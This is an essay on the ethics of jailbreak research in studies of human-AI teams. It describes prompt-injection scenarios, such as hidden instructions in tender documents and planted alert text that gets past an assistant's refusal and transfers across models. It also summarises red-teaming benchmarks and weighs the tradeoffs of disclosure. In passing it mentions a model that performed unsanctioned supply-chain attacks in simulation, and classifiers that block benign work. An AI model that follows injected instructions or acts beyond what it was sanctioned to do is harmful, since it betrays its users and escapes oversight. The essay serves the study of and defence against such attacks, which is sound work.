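# The ethics of jailbreak research in the study of human-AI teams

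## What jailbreak research is and how it enters the study of human-AI teams

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its developer's safeguards against giving harmful help. Jailbreak research is the deliberate search for such methods by people who want to measure them, explain them or get them fixed. Most of it happens in computer security and machine learning, where researchers study the model itself. A smaller and more awkward part happens in the study of human-AI teams, where psychologists, engineers and computer scientists look at how people work alongside an AI system and how they cope when it goes wrong. These researchers sometimes need a bypass to run an experiment, and sometimes find one by accident. Either way, what they learn is dual use, meaning it can help a developer repair a system or an attacker abuse one.

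### Safeguards and the ways round them

A safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model by teaching it to refuse certain requests, and add others outside it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of classifiers, which are programs that judge whether an exchange is harmful. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to those that need more. The classifiers judge the model's answer together with the conversation around it, because an earlier generation looked at answers in isolation and attackers could exploit that.

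A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The line between them depends on the test. Cunningham and colleagues set eight target queries and asked whether any attack could draw answers to all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would give. No attack succeeded in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile users do. This result is the builders' report on their own system, and it doesn't rule out an attack that gets full answers to seven of the eight queries, which would fail the test but still be very useful to an attacker.

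In a statement on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that can very broadly bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company says that testers had not found one, that someone probably will, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. A developer has an obvious interest in lowering expectations, but Microsoft gives similar advice in an undated guide to AI jailbreaks, which recommends assuming that any generative model could be susceptible and limiting the damage in advance. A researcher who looks for a narrow jailbreak should therefore expect to find one, though its severity may be hard to judge because, as Anthropic also points out, the field has no agreed scale.

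In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system will read (an email, a web page, a log file), and the system then acts against the wishes of the person using it. Terminology varies, and Microsoft treats prompt injection as one of two families of jailbreak. In the "classic" kind, an authorised user expands their own powers over the system, and in the other, a third party plants the instructions. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because an injected instruction need not ask for anything that a safeguard would refuse. Filing an invoice as paid, for example, is harmless in itself but can do harm when the instruction comes from an outsider. An injection can also include a jailbreak, if the outsider wants something the system would normally refuse to do.

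A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training, through the same text box that everybody uses, whereas an ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code. If a program fails to check a password, an engineer can stop the attack by correcting the faulty line, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to correct. As Microsoft notes, the same input will not always produce the same output, so a researcher has to count how often a jailbreak succeeds over many attempts. A developer who retrains the model or adds a filter may only lower that rate. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or patch the copies people have already downloaded.

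A plain model error needs no adversary. An assistant might, for example, mislabel a dangerous warning because the warning was unusual. To the person reading the label, an error and a manipulation can look identical, which complicates experiments. A study might show that people catch an assistant's ordinary mistakes but leave open whether they would catch sabotage, because ordinary mistakes occur where the model is weak, while a manipulator chooses where to introduce them.

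### Teams and calibrated trust

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee counts an AI system as a member if it has its own role and responsibilities and works interdependently with the others. An assistant that decides which warnings a person sees first easily qualifies, because what the person does next depends on that order, but a spell-checker probably would not. The committee adds that calling the system a teammate does not imply that people give up control or that the system resembles a human, and it prefers to compare human-AI teams to human-animal teams.

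The same report defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on the AI as much as its reliability warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, distinguishes trust, which is what people feel about a system, from reliance, which is what they do with its advice. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

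Raees and Papangelis also observe that a person can do well with an accurate system just by complying with it, without telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. This matters for security. Suppose an assistant sorts 95 of every 100 warnings correctly. An analyst who never checks its work also gets 95 right, and a questionnaire might well show that her trust matches the assistant's accuracy. If an intruder chooses which five warnings the assistant gets wrong, her score stays the same, but she misses the ones that would have revealed the break-in.

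So calibrated trust, measured as an average, is a weak defence against manipulation. The National Academies committee gives two more reasons for caution, which apply with or without an attacker. First, experimental results conflict on whether calibration improves performance, and it makes no difference where the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, presumably because a person who rightly doubts the machine has no better answer to use instead. Second, most research on trust in teams and automation assumes that the members share a goal, which the committee thinks needs examining. That assumption clearly fails when an assistant is following an outsider's instructions.

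### Three ways a bypass enters team research

What separates them is who does the bypassing.

Sometimes a human member of the team gets round a safeguard to finish a job. For example, a hospital security officer who has caught a malicious program might ask an AI assistant to explain what it does. The assistant may refuse because the request resembles one from somebody who wants to write such a program. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that Fable 5's classifiers can block benign prompts when they cannot clearly establish that a request is safe, even though its developer counts taking malware apart as benign work. If the officer rewords her request until it goes through, a researcher observing her, perhaps to learn how staff cope with over-cautious tools, will have a log that contains both a working bypass and evidence that the officer broke her employer's rules or the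 developer's terms. The officer could lose her account or her job. If the log leaks, or if colleagues pass the method around, people with no connection to the hospital are also at risk.

In other cases, an outsider manipulates the team's AI member. For example, a procurement officer might use an assistant to summarise and rank bids, and one bidder might hide instructions for the assistant in its tender document. If the assistant follows them, the honest bidders lose the contract, the employer overpays, and the officer takes the blame for a ranking she did not corrupt. Microsoft rates an incident as limited when harmful output reaches only the user who asked for it, and as more severe when the system takes automated actions or its output reaches other people. By that standard, incidents involving a manipulated AI team member will often be more severe, because other people act on its work.

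In the remaining case, the researcher makes the AI member fail in order to observe the people. In a simulated pharmacy, an experimenter might have a dose-checking assistant approve a dangerous dose for an invented patient and see whether the pharmacist objects. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, gave drone-surveillance teams systematically misleading cues. The most obvious risks are to the participants. The experimenter has deceived them, some may doubt their competence afterward, and a manager who sees the results could hold them against someone. Real patients could be harmed too. Trust can drop sharply after a person sees an AI make an error, according to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and a pharmacist who carries that distrust back to work may start to ignore a real tool that is usually right.

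Researchers can sometimes run an experiment like this without a jailbreak by scripting the wrong answers. Seven of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. An attacker learns nothing from a scripted failure, but the script relies on the experimenter's guess about how a manipulated assistant would behave, and that guess may be wrong. A lab that wants to know whether people notice real manipulation therefore has a reason to manipulate a real system, and a group of psychologists can end up with a working jailbreak in its files.

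### The analyst-team study

An invented case makes the ethical questions easier to argue about. Two security analysts share a shift with an AI assistant. Monitoring software raises hundreds of alerts, which are automatic warnings that something on a network looks odd. The assistant sorts them by urgency, and the analysts investigate from the top of the list. A university lab wants to know whether analysts would notice if an intruder had manipulated the assistant into ranking important alerts low. It recruits working analysts, which is unusual, since 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review drew on novices. The lab sets up a test network with made-up alerts and plants instructions in the text of some of them, as an intruder might.

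There is reason to expect many analysts to miss it. The National Academies report describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teaming, finds that people accept more autonomy from an AI system in routine work and prefer less once actions become uncertain or hard to reverse. This pattern is clear in responses to cyber incidents. Sorting alerts is the routine part of that work, where people would most readily leave the assistant alone, so it is a good place for an intruder to interfere.

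It is unknown whether the second analyst helps. In the one study that Kargarnovin and colleagues classify under security and identity, people were much more likely to accept a recommendation when the AI and a human teammate agreed, and often sided with the human when they disagreed. A suspicious analyst might therefore keep a teammate from being misled, or a complacent one might persuade a teammate to accept the AI's recommendation. Results from similar settings don't show which would happen, which is a fair argument for running the two-analyst study.

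The pilot does not go as planned, because the developer has trained the assistant to refuse to help conceal an intrusion, and the planted instructions have no effect at first. The researchers try variations and find a kind of wording that gets past the refusal in a good share of attempts. To check whether the wording works only on this assistant, a doctoral student tries it on models from other developers, and it works on those too.

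Working on several models does not make the bypass universal. The lab knows that it defeats one kind of refusal on several systems; it does not know what else the wording unlocks. Finding out would mean sending those systems a range of harmful requests, which is a long way from a study of analysts' attention. The lab now has to decide four things, and each one interferes with the others:

- Whether to continue. The lab could run the experiment with the bypass, replace it with scripted failures, or stop. It could also investigate the bypass further, which would tell everyone more about the danger and would produce more dangerous material.
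- How to protect the participants. Warning the analysts that someone may have manipulated the assistant would put them on guard and spoil the measurement. Saying nothing means deceiving professionals about a test of their professional competence.
- Whom to tell. The assistant's developer is the obvious candidate, but the other developers have the same problem, and a government body may have an interest. A prompt report could also lead to a fix that ends the experiment halfway through, so the lab has a selfish reason to wait.
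- What to publish. Other researchers need enough detail to check the result, and some of that detail would serve an attacker. The finding about people, on the other hand, may not depend on the exact wording at all.

Little published work joins the ethics of jailbreaking to the study of human-AI teams. Of the 104 studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, only five had ethics as their main subject, and security and identity made up 1% of the total. None of the nine categories in their coding scheme is about hostile manipulation of the AI member. These figures understate the relevant work a little, because the review classes the cyber-incident study under emergency response and a search for "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration" will miss papers that security researchers publish under other names. But people in security also report a gap. Digital Futures' *Jailbreaking AI*,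 a Swedish project, aims to help connect technical jailbreak research with human-centred research on digital harm. It has planned a workshop on ethical methods of red teaming, which suggests that its organisers do not regard those methods as settled.

Guidance for the lab has to come from neighbouring fields. Computer-security researchers have argued for decades about whether to hunt for flaws and how to report them. Human-subjects ethics, which developed from medical and psychological experiments, deals with consent, deception and risk to participants. The disclosure practice of AI developers is much newer, and it is the only one of the three that deals specifically with jailbreaks. None of them fully covers this research. Security ethics offers little help when an experiment leaves an analyst feeling humiliated, and a board that reviews human-subjects research may never ask about people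 outside the study whom a published bypass could harm.

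## The argument that researchers should look for jailbreaks

The usual case for jailbreak research comes from computer security, where people have long defended the hunt for software flaws in much the same way. It has four premises:

1. Deployed safeguards have flaws.
2. Hostile users will find those flaws.
3. Outside researchers find flaws that developers miss or do not report.
4. What researchers find leads to better protection.

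If all four premises are true, people are safer when researchers look for jailbreaks than when only attackers do. Each is a factual claim, and tests from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for or against it.

### Flaws in deployed safeguards

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in June and July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. Because there are more than 100 million valid combinations, they drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more by hand. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To keep costs down,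 they tried every attack on a few requests first and ran the full set only for attacks that did well. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it drew detailed, relevant help on at least 75% of the requests in a single domain. This standard is easier to meet than the one used to test Constitutional Classifiers++, where an attack had to get full answers to all eight target queries.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
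|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, roughly the least a search would cost if there is anything to find. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Testing also found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

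Despite the zeros, there is evidence that deployed safeguards have flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse against the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the developer's safety report on the model, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them kept working through long tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI had an incentive to play this down, which makes its account easier to believe.

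The two results are compatible. Unlike real attackers, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy behind it, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI's testers could also adjust an attack after watching it fail, whereas FAR.AI left out methods that search against a live target because they cost too much to run at that scale. FAR.AI sent only chat messages and did not give the models long tasks with tools. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported. The results for GPT-5.5 differed in a similar way: FAR.AI found nothing, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI had taken six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

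Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Even if FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks fairly represent the 100 million combinations, no successes in 1,000 tries is compatible, by a standard rule of thumb, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 working jailbreaks. That estimate ignores every technique outside the 67. The automated graders also overlooked 23.6% of the real successes in a sample of 600 responses that people checked. If those misses fell evenly, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not be counted.

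Timm and colleagues therefore call their benchmark a Minimal Standard. A developer fails it if people can reliably use known or easily discovered versions of these attacks to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that fails has not adopted defences that its competitors already use and have described publicly. Passing shows that these particular attacks did not work, which is useful to know but falls far short of proving that the system is secure.

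The claim that deployed safeguards have flaws holds even though some tests found no jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested by then. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### Who else would find them

If developers succeed in that aim, a flaw may stay hidden from hostile users. The time experts need to find a jailbreak gives some idea of developers' progress. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. On one, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the model answer a wide range of requests about biological misuse. On the other, a similar result took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. AISI does not name the models, so the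 gap may reflect two companies' different priorities as much as six months of progress. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended domains. Progress elsewhere was much more limited, and some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks.

Hostile users will almost certainly find a way to jailbreak weakly defended models. About 6% of the attacks FAR.AI assembled at random were universal on Grok 4.5, and most of the components were already public. Someone who fails to jailbreak one model can try another.

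The claim is much weaker for the better-defended models. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did, and an attacker has to search without attracting attention, since OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly set off its monitors. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) criticises unrealistic attack research on this ground, arguing that an attack on a hosted model has to succeed in a limited number of attempts because the company can patch the model or ban the user in the meantime. But a well-funded group could easily afford seven hours of expert time.

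None of these tests measures how often attackers independently find the same jailbreak as a researcher, so "they would have found it anyway" is a guess. It is a good guess when the jailbreak is assembled from public parts, but a much weaker one when the method is new. Whether the people who find a jailbreak then do serious harm with it is a separate question.

### What outsiders add

OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks to find flaws in GPT-5.6, and it brought in four private red-teaming organisations for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks, so outsiders can find flaws that a diligent developer misses.

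Unlike most outside researchers, however, AISI had the developer's cooperation and could watch the safeguards from the inside. A university lab with an ordinary account has neither advantage, so it is presumably much less likely to find something that OpenAI overlooked.

FAR.AI's position was closer to that of an ordinary customer, since it reached the models through the developers' APIs. The weaknesses it found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have been hard to discover. The results don't show whether SpaceXAI and Google had missed them or knew about them and had other priorities. FAR.AI added a comparison of competitors, which a developer with a bad score would have little reason to publish. Developers sometimes publish bad news (AISI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol are public because OpenAI published them), but outsiders can't count on it.

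Researchers can defend looking for jailbreaks by arguing that attackers would find the flaws anyway, or that developers need help finding them. A single jailbreak will rarely support both arguments well, because the easier a flaw is to find, the more likely hostile users are to find it and the less the developer needs a researcher to point it out. For easy flaws, the better defence is that publicity may push a negligent developer to act. For hard ones, it is that the developer gains time before somebody hostile finds the flaw, which helps only if the report reaches someone who will act on it.

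### From finding to fix

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks is an example of research that led to a repair. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after further work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies describes how his team at AISI similarly worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks.

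However, the rate of zero applies only to that one attack. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

The academic record is more discouraging. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later evaluations found flaws in most of the past decade's seemingly successful defences, which contributed little measurable progress. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that progress has been slow even on toy problems, such as making a model withstand tiny changes to its input, and argues that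 the shift to large language models has made matters worse.

Much of the disagreement is about what "protection" means. Nobody has achieved it if it means that no attack works. But if it means making attacks harder, then increasing the time an attack takes from 10 minutes to seven hours is protection. AISI argues that even a delay is valuable, because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and common. The second meaning seems right, since banks still use safes even though a skilled burglar can open them.

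Even so, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from individual findings. AISI credits extra layers of safeguards as well as the effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and a developer could add layers without knowing of any particular attack. A fix in one domain also may not help in others. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biological requests fell from 10 to none between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

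Stronger safeguards can also burden legitimate users. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they can interfere with benign work. This can affect people such as the hospital officer who wants to know what a malicious program does.

Reporting a jailbreak in an open-weight model cannot protect the copies already in circulation. But an attacker who has the parameters can usually break the safeguards by briefly retraining the model, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the jailbreak gives that attacker little. Researchers therefore have to justify looking for jailbreaks in these models by what they learn from them.

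### One more jailbreak

These arguments don't show that any particular researcher should look for jailbreaks. Somebody should inspect bridges, but it doesn't follow that every engineer should. The general case for jailbreak research can be sound even if most individual jailbreaks add almost nothing.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post in the Blogposts series of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years. He complains that people now chase slightly higher success rates. He suggests that researchers first consider whether they are likely to find a new vulnerability or only a better attack on an old one. Researchers already know that role-play can get past safeguards, so they learn nothing from another fictional scenario. They also learn nothing from a small variation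 that defeats a patch, because patches don't remove the underlying weakness. He also observes that researchers still measure robustness with an early automated attack and largely ignore its marginally better successors.

FAR.AI's results support his argument in one respect. The expert-built attacks worked best on the same combinations of model and domain where random attacks already worked, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A tester who already has 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would learn little more about where its safeguards are weak by finding the next 385.

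Wang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, are more concerned about what researchers choose to attack. They want researchers to test actual products against clear safety rules, using attackers with realistic means, and to study the whole system, including the monitoring, staff and users around a product. A jailbreak that works on a bare model may fail when somebody is monitoring the system, and a test of the bare model can't show that.

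Rando records several replies to his post. One is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees but would rather see them work on more promising problems. Students can also learn by reproducing published attacks, which doesn't create new bypasses. Another reply is that systems are getting harder to break. Rando accepts this too, but he attributes most of the added difficulty to complicated closed products and thinks the underlying problem remains unsolved. The most awkward reply is that researchers are poor judges of their own impact and tend to think their own paper is the one worth writing, which is a good reason to have somebody else apply whatever standard the field adopts.

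The two critiques suggest a simple test of scientific value. A project that creates or uses a bypass should do at least one of these things:

- Reveal a new kind of failure, meaning one that would surprise people who know the existing categories of attack.
- Measure a defence, with a stated set of attacks and a count of failures as well as successes, so that others can compare results.
- Show something about people, such as whether they notice a manipulated assistant or what they do once they suspect one.

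Neither critique explicitly proposes the last of these, but it follows from treating users as part of the system. An analyst who catches bad rankings is also a safeguard, and someone has to find out how well she catches them.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is useful as a measurement, even though nearly all its components were old. A paper that reports another rewording of a familiar trick, with a success rate but no comparison, is not useful. Even when research is useful, its benefits still have to outweigh its harms.

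### Does the analyst-team study need its bypass?

In the analyst-team study, the lab's wording got past a refusal and then worked on models from other developers. Researchers already know that some attacks transfer between models, and a phrase found by trial and error probably belongs to a familiar category, so the lab would have to compare it with published methods before calling it a discovery. The lab also has not measured a defence. A doctoral student tried the wording on several systems without a fixed set of requests or a plan for counting failures.

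The study may well show something about people, but the bypass probably doesn't contribute to that. If the alert that would reveal the intrusion is number 180 on an analyst's list, she faces the same problem whether an injected instruction, a bug or a researcher with a spreadsheet put it there. Researchers can therefore use a scripted ranking to answer the basic question of whether analysts look far enough down the list to notice it.

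The lab doesn't have to guess how a manipulated assistant would behave, which is the usual worry about scripts, because its pilot has already produced manipulated rankings. It can remove the planted wording and replay those rankings to every participant. Replay also has a scientific advantage, since all the analysts see the same failure, whereas a live bypass works only on some attempts.

Replay is not enough once analysts can talk to the assistant. A suspicious analyst might ask why an alert ranks so low, and a manipulated assistant might defend the ranking, contradict itself or mention the strange instruction it had read. Its answer could expose the intruder, and no script will cover every question. The lab could ask the developer for a version without the relevant refusal, or modify an open-weight model on its own machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks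 in simulations* (2026) is a partial precedent. AISI had language models simulate the entire environment, so that no action could reach a real target, and ran GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers turned off. A university may not get that kind of cooperation, and a model without the refusal may behave differently from one that an intruder has manipulated. But that difference is unlikely to matter much for most questions about analysts' attention.

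The bypass is hardest to do without if the lab wants to know how often an intruder would beat the whole team, but even then the lab can measure two rates separately. If the planted instructions work in 40% of attempts, and analysts miss half of the resulting bad rankings, the intruder succeeds about 20% of the time. The lab can get the first figure from tests without human participants, preferably run by the developer or with its help, and the second from replay. Multiplying them gives the wrong answer if failed attempts make analysts more alert to later ones, for instance because the assistant openly refuses an instruction that nobody on the shift remembers giving. The lab can deal with that by replaying some of the failures too.

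## How much a published jailbreak adds to what attackers can do

Replaying old rankings would let the analyst-team lab run its experiment without a live bypass, but the jailbreak's wording would still be in the lab's files, and a co-author or a journal may want it in the paper. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "information hazard" as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A jailbreak is hazardous because of what it can get a model to produce, though its text is rarely harmful to read.

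The hazard of publishing a jailbreak depends on the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. The worst answer it produced can be a poor measure of that hazard, because an attacker may be able to get the same thing easily elsewhere. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, gives an example in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline with a flood of traffic, because black-market services already sell such attacks. If the jailbroken model could run a better attack than those services sell, the gain would be the improvement.

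The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that weaknesses differ from system to system, so an attacker's nearest substitute for a published jailbreak is often another company's model. A jailbreak for a well-defended model therefore adds little if attackers could get the same help from a poorly defended one, but it adds a lot if the well-defended model is much more capable.

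Even if a jailbreak gives attackers a large capability gain, publishing it does harm only by extending that gain to attackers who don't already have it. When attackers have passed a technique around for months, some will usually still have missed it. Bostrom called the risk of drawing notice to something already public an "attention hazard". A paper that picks one prompt out of thousands on a forum and shows that it works saves attackers the trouble of sorting through them.

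### Weighing publication

A simple inequality puts these quantities together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A researcher can justify publishing now only if

V > (1 − q) × u × g

where V is the defensive value of publication, q is the chance that attackers already have the technique, u is the chance that publication leads to misuse, and g is the harm that misuse would do beyond what available substitutes allow. V and g have to be in the same units. Suppose that V is 5, u is 0.2 and g starts at 100.

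| Situation | q | g | Risk: (1 − q) × u × g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers probably don't have the technique | 0.1 | 100 | 18 | Withhold |
| Attackers probably have it | 0.9 | 100 | 2 | Publish |
| Attackers probably don't have it, but a fix has removed 95% of the harm | 0.1 | 5 | 0.9 | Publish |

With no fix, publication comes out ahead only if q is above 0.75, so a researcher needs to be fairly confident that attackers already have the technique before using that as a reason to publish. The fix could be somewhat less effective than assumed. If q is 0.1, removing just over 72% of the harm would be enough. V may also fall after a fix, because part of the reason to publish was to warn users or put pressure on the developer, but in the last row publication still comes out ahead as long as V stays above 0.9.

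Researchers should calculate V as a difference too, counting only what publication adds beyond a private report to the developer. The private report may produce most of the protection. Publication also informs other developers of the flaw, lets users take precautions, and allows other researchers to check the result. If a lab credits its paper with a fix that a private report would have achieved, it will overestimate V and publish too often.

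The inequality leaves out several things that can change the answer. The first is that a jailbreak may also work on other models. Suppose the same wording works on four companies' products and each accounts for a quarter of the harm. If one company removes 95% of its share, g falls only from 100 to about 76, and the risk at q = 0.1 is still nearly 14. The analyst-team lab's wording also worked on models from other developers, so if the lab tells only the company whose assistant it tested, the fix may look complete to the lab but leave most of the danger in place.

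Some scoring systems do count transfer. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. It gives a weight of 25% to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the range of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% to the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. But the formula doesn't consider whether attackers could get the same output elsewhere, so a technique that extracts textbook material from every vendor could outscore one that extracts something dangerous from a single vendor.

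Publication also can't be undone, whereas a lab that withholds a jailbreak can still publish it later. When the two sides of the inequality are close, this favours waiting, perhaps under an embargo, in which the people who know of a flaw agree to keep it from the public for a set period. But waiting also does harm if attackers are already using the technique and knowing about it would help potential victims protect themselves.

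The estimates may also be too rough to settle the decision. If the lab can only say that q is between 0.1 and 0.9, the risk could be anywhere from 18 down to 2, and V = 5 falls inside that range. Estimates of g are worse because they depend mostly on rare disasters. A 1% chance that the harm is 10,000 instead of 100 roughly doubles the expected harm, and nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by looking at a chat log. Precise numbers would therefore be misleading, and the inequality is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on.

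Finally, the sum of benefits and harms doesn't show who bears the harm. The researcher gets a publication, the developer gets a free test and security staff get a warning, while the harm may fall on a hospital's patients, who gain little and had no say. A small net benefit is a weak justification for imposing a serious risk on them.

### Misuse, trade and the quality of the answers

Evidence about real attackers could replace some of the guesses about how much published jailbreaks help them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It matched the account holders' activity to 482 techniques in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. This is good evidence that people misuse AI models, because Anthropic could see the activity directly, though it covers only the people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic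 analysed summaries that it wrote itself. It is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because a user can break the policy with requests that the model never refuses. The number of bans therefore does not show how many people needed a jailbreak, let alone a published one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make more direct claims in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and they write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive operations. If these reports are right, u is not close to zero for jailbreaks in general. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave are passing on other people's findings in an essay that argues for better reporting channels, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They also don't trace the methods to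 their origin, and a group that learned from a forum or by trial and error would have done the same if no researcher had ever published anything.

According to the essay, some former Boko Haram members said they would use chemical or biological weapons. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show that a jailbroken model would enable them to do so. Estimating u requires evidence of both intent and ability, and some sign that the group would use a newly published technique instead of one it already has.

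There is also some evidence, from one research firm, that jailbreaks are sold. *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, an article in the business technology outlet IT Brew, describes research by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks threats on social platforms. He found that people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They promote them on X, which also leads newcomers to the other sites, though Aliapoulios calls his view of X more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. The article gives no prices or volumes that would indicate the size of the market, and its one detailed anecdote of a sale on Telegram is about stolen company data, not a jailbreak.

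Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's own warning that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell it. This is plausible, but it describes an incentive and is not evidence that anyone has sold a jailbreak.

Trade in jailbreaks is a reason to worry less about publishing jailbreaks that are already circulating and more about publishing new ones. Where people already swap a technique on Discord, q is high and a paper adds little. But the same communities could pick up a new technique from a paper, improve it and pass it on, which makes u higher.

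The harm from misuse also depends on how good the jailbroken model's answers are. A model may agree to help and then give wrong instructions, either because it never knew the right ones or because the jailbreak has degraded its reasoning. The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI's CyberGym test, in which the jailbroken GPT-5.6 did almost as well as the normal one. The exercises have checkable solutions, so the result measures competence as well as willingness. But it comes from one model and one jailbreak, which OpenAI selected for being good. A cruder method, such as one that forces the model to write in code, could make the answers much worse.

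How much a jailbreak adds is harder to tell outside cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 a universal jailbreak got clear, step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon from SpaceXAI's model. Clear guidance may still be wrong, and nobody can ethically check it by following it. An expert can judge parts of it on paper, but a novice who gets a fluent, mistaken answer has no such expert to ask. A bypass that gives correct help in one answer out of five may be nearly useless to a novice but quite useful to a specialist who can pick out the correct answer.

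### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

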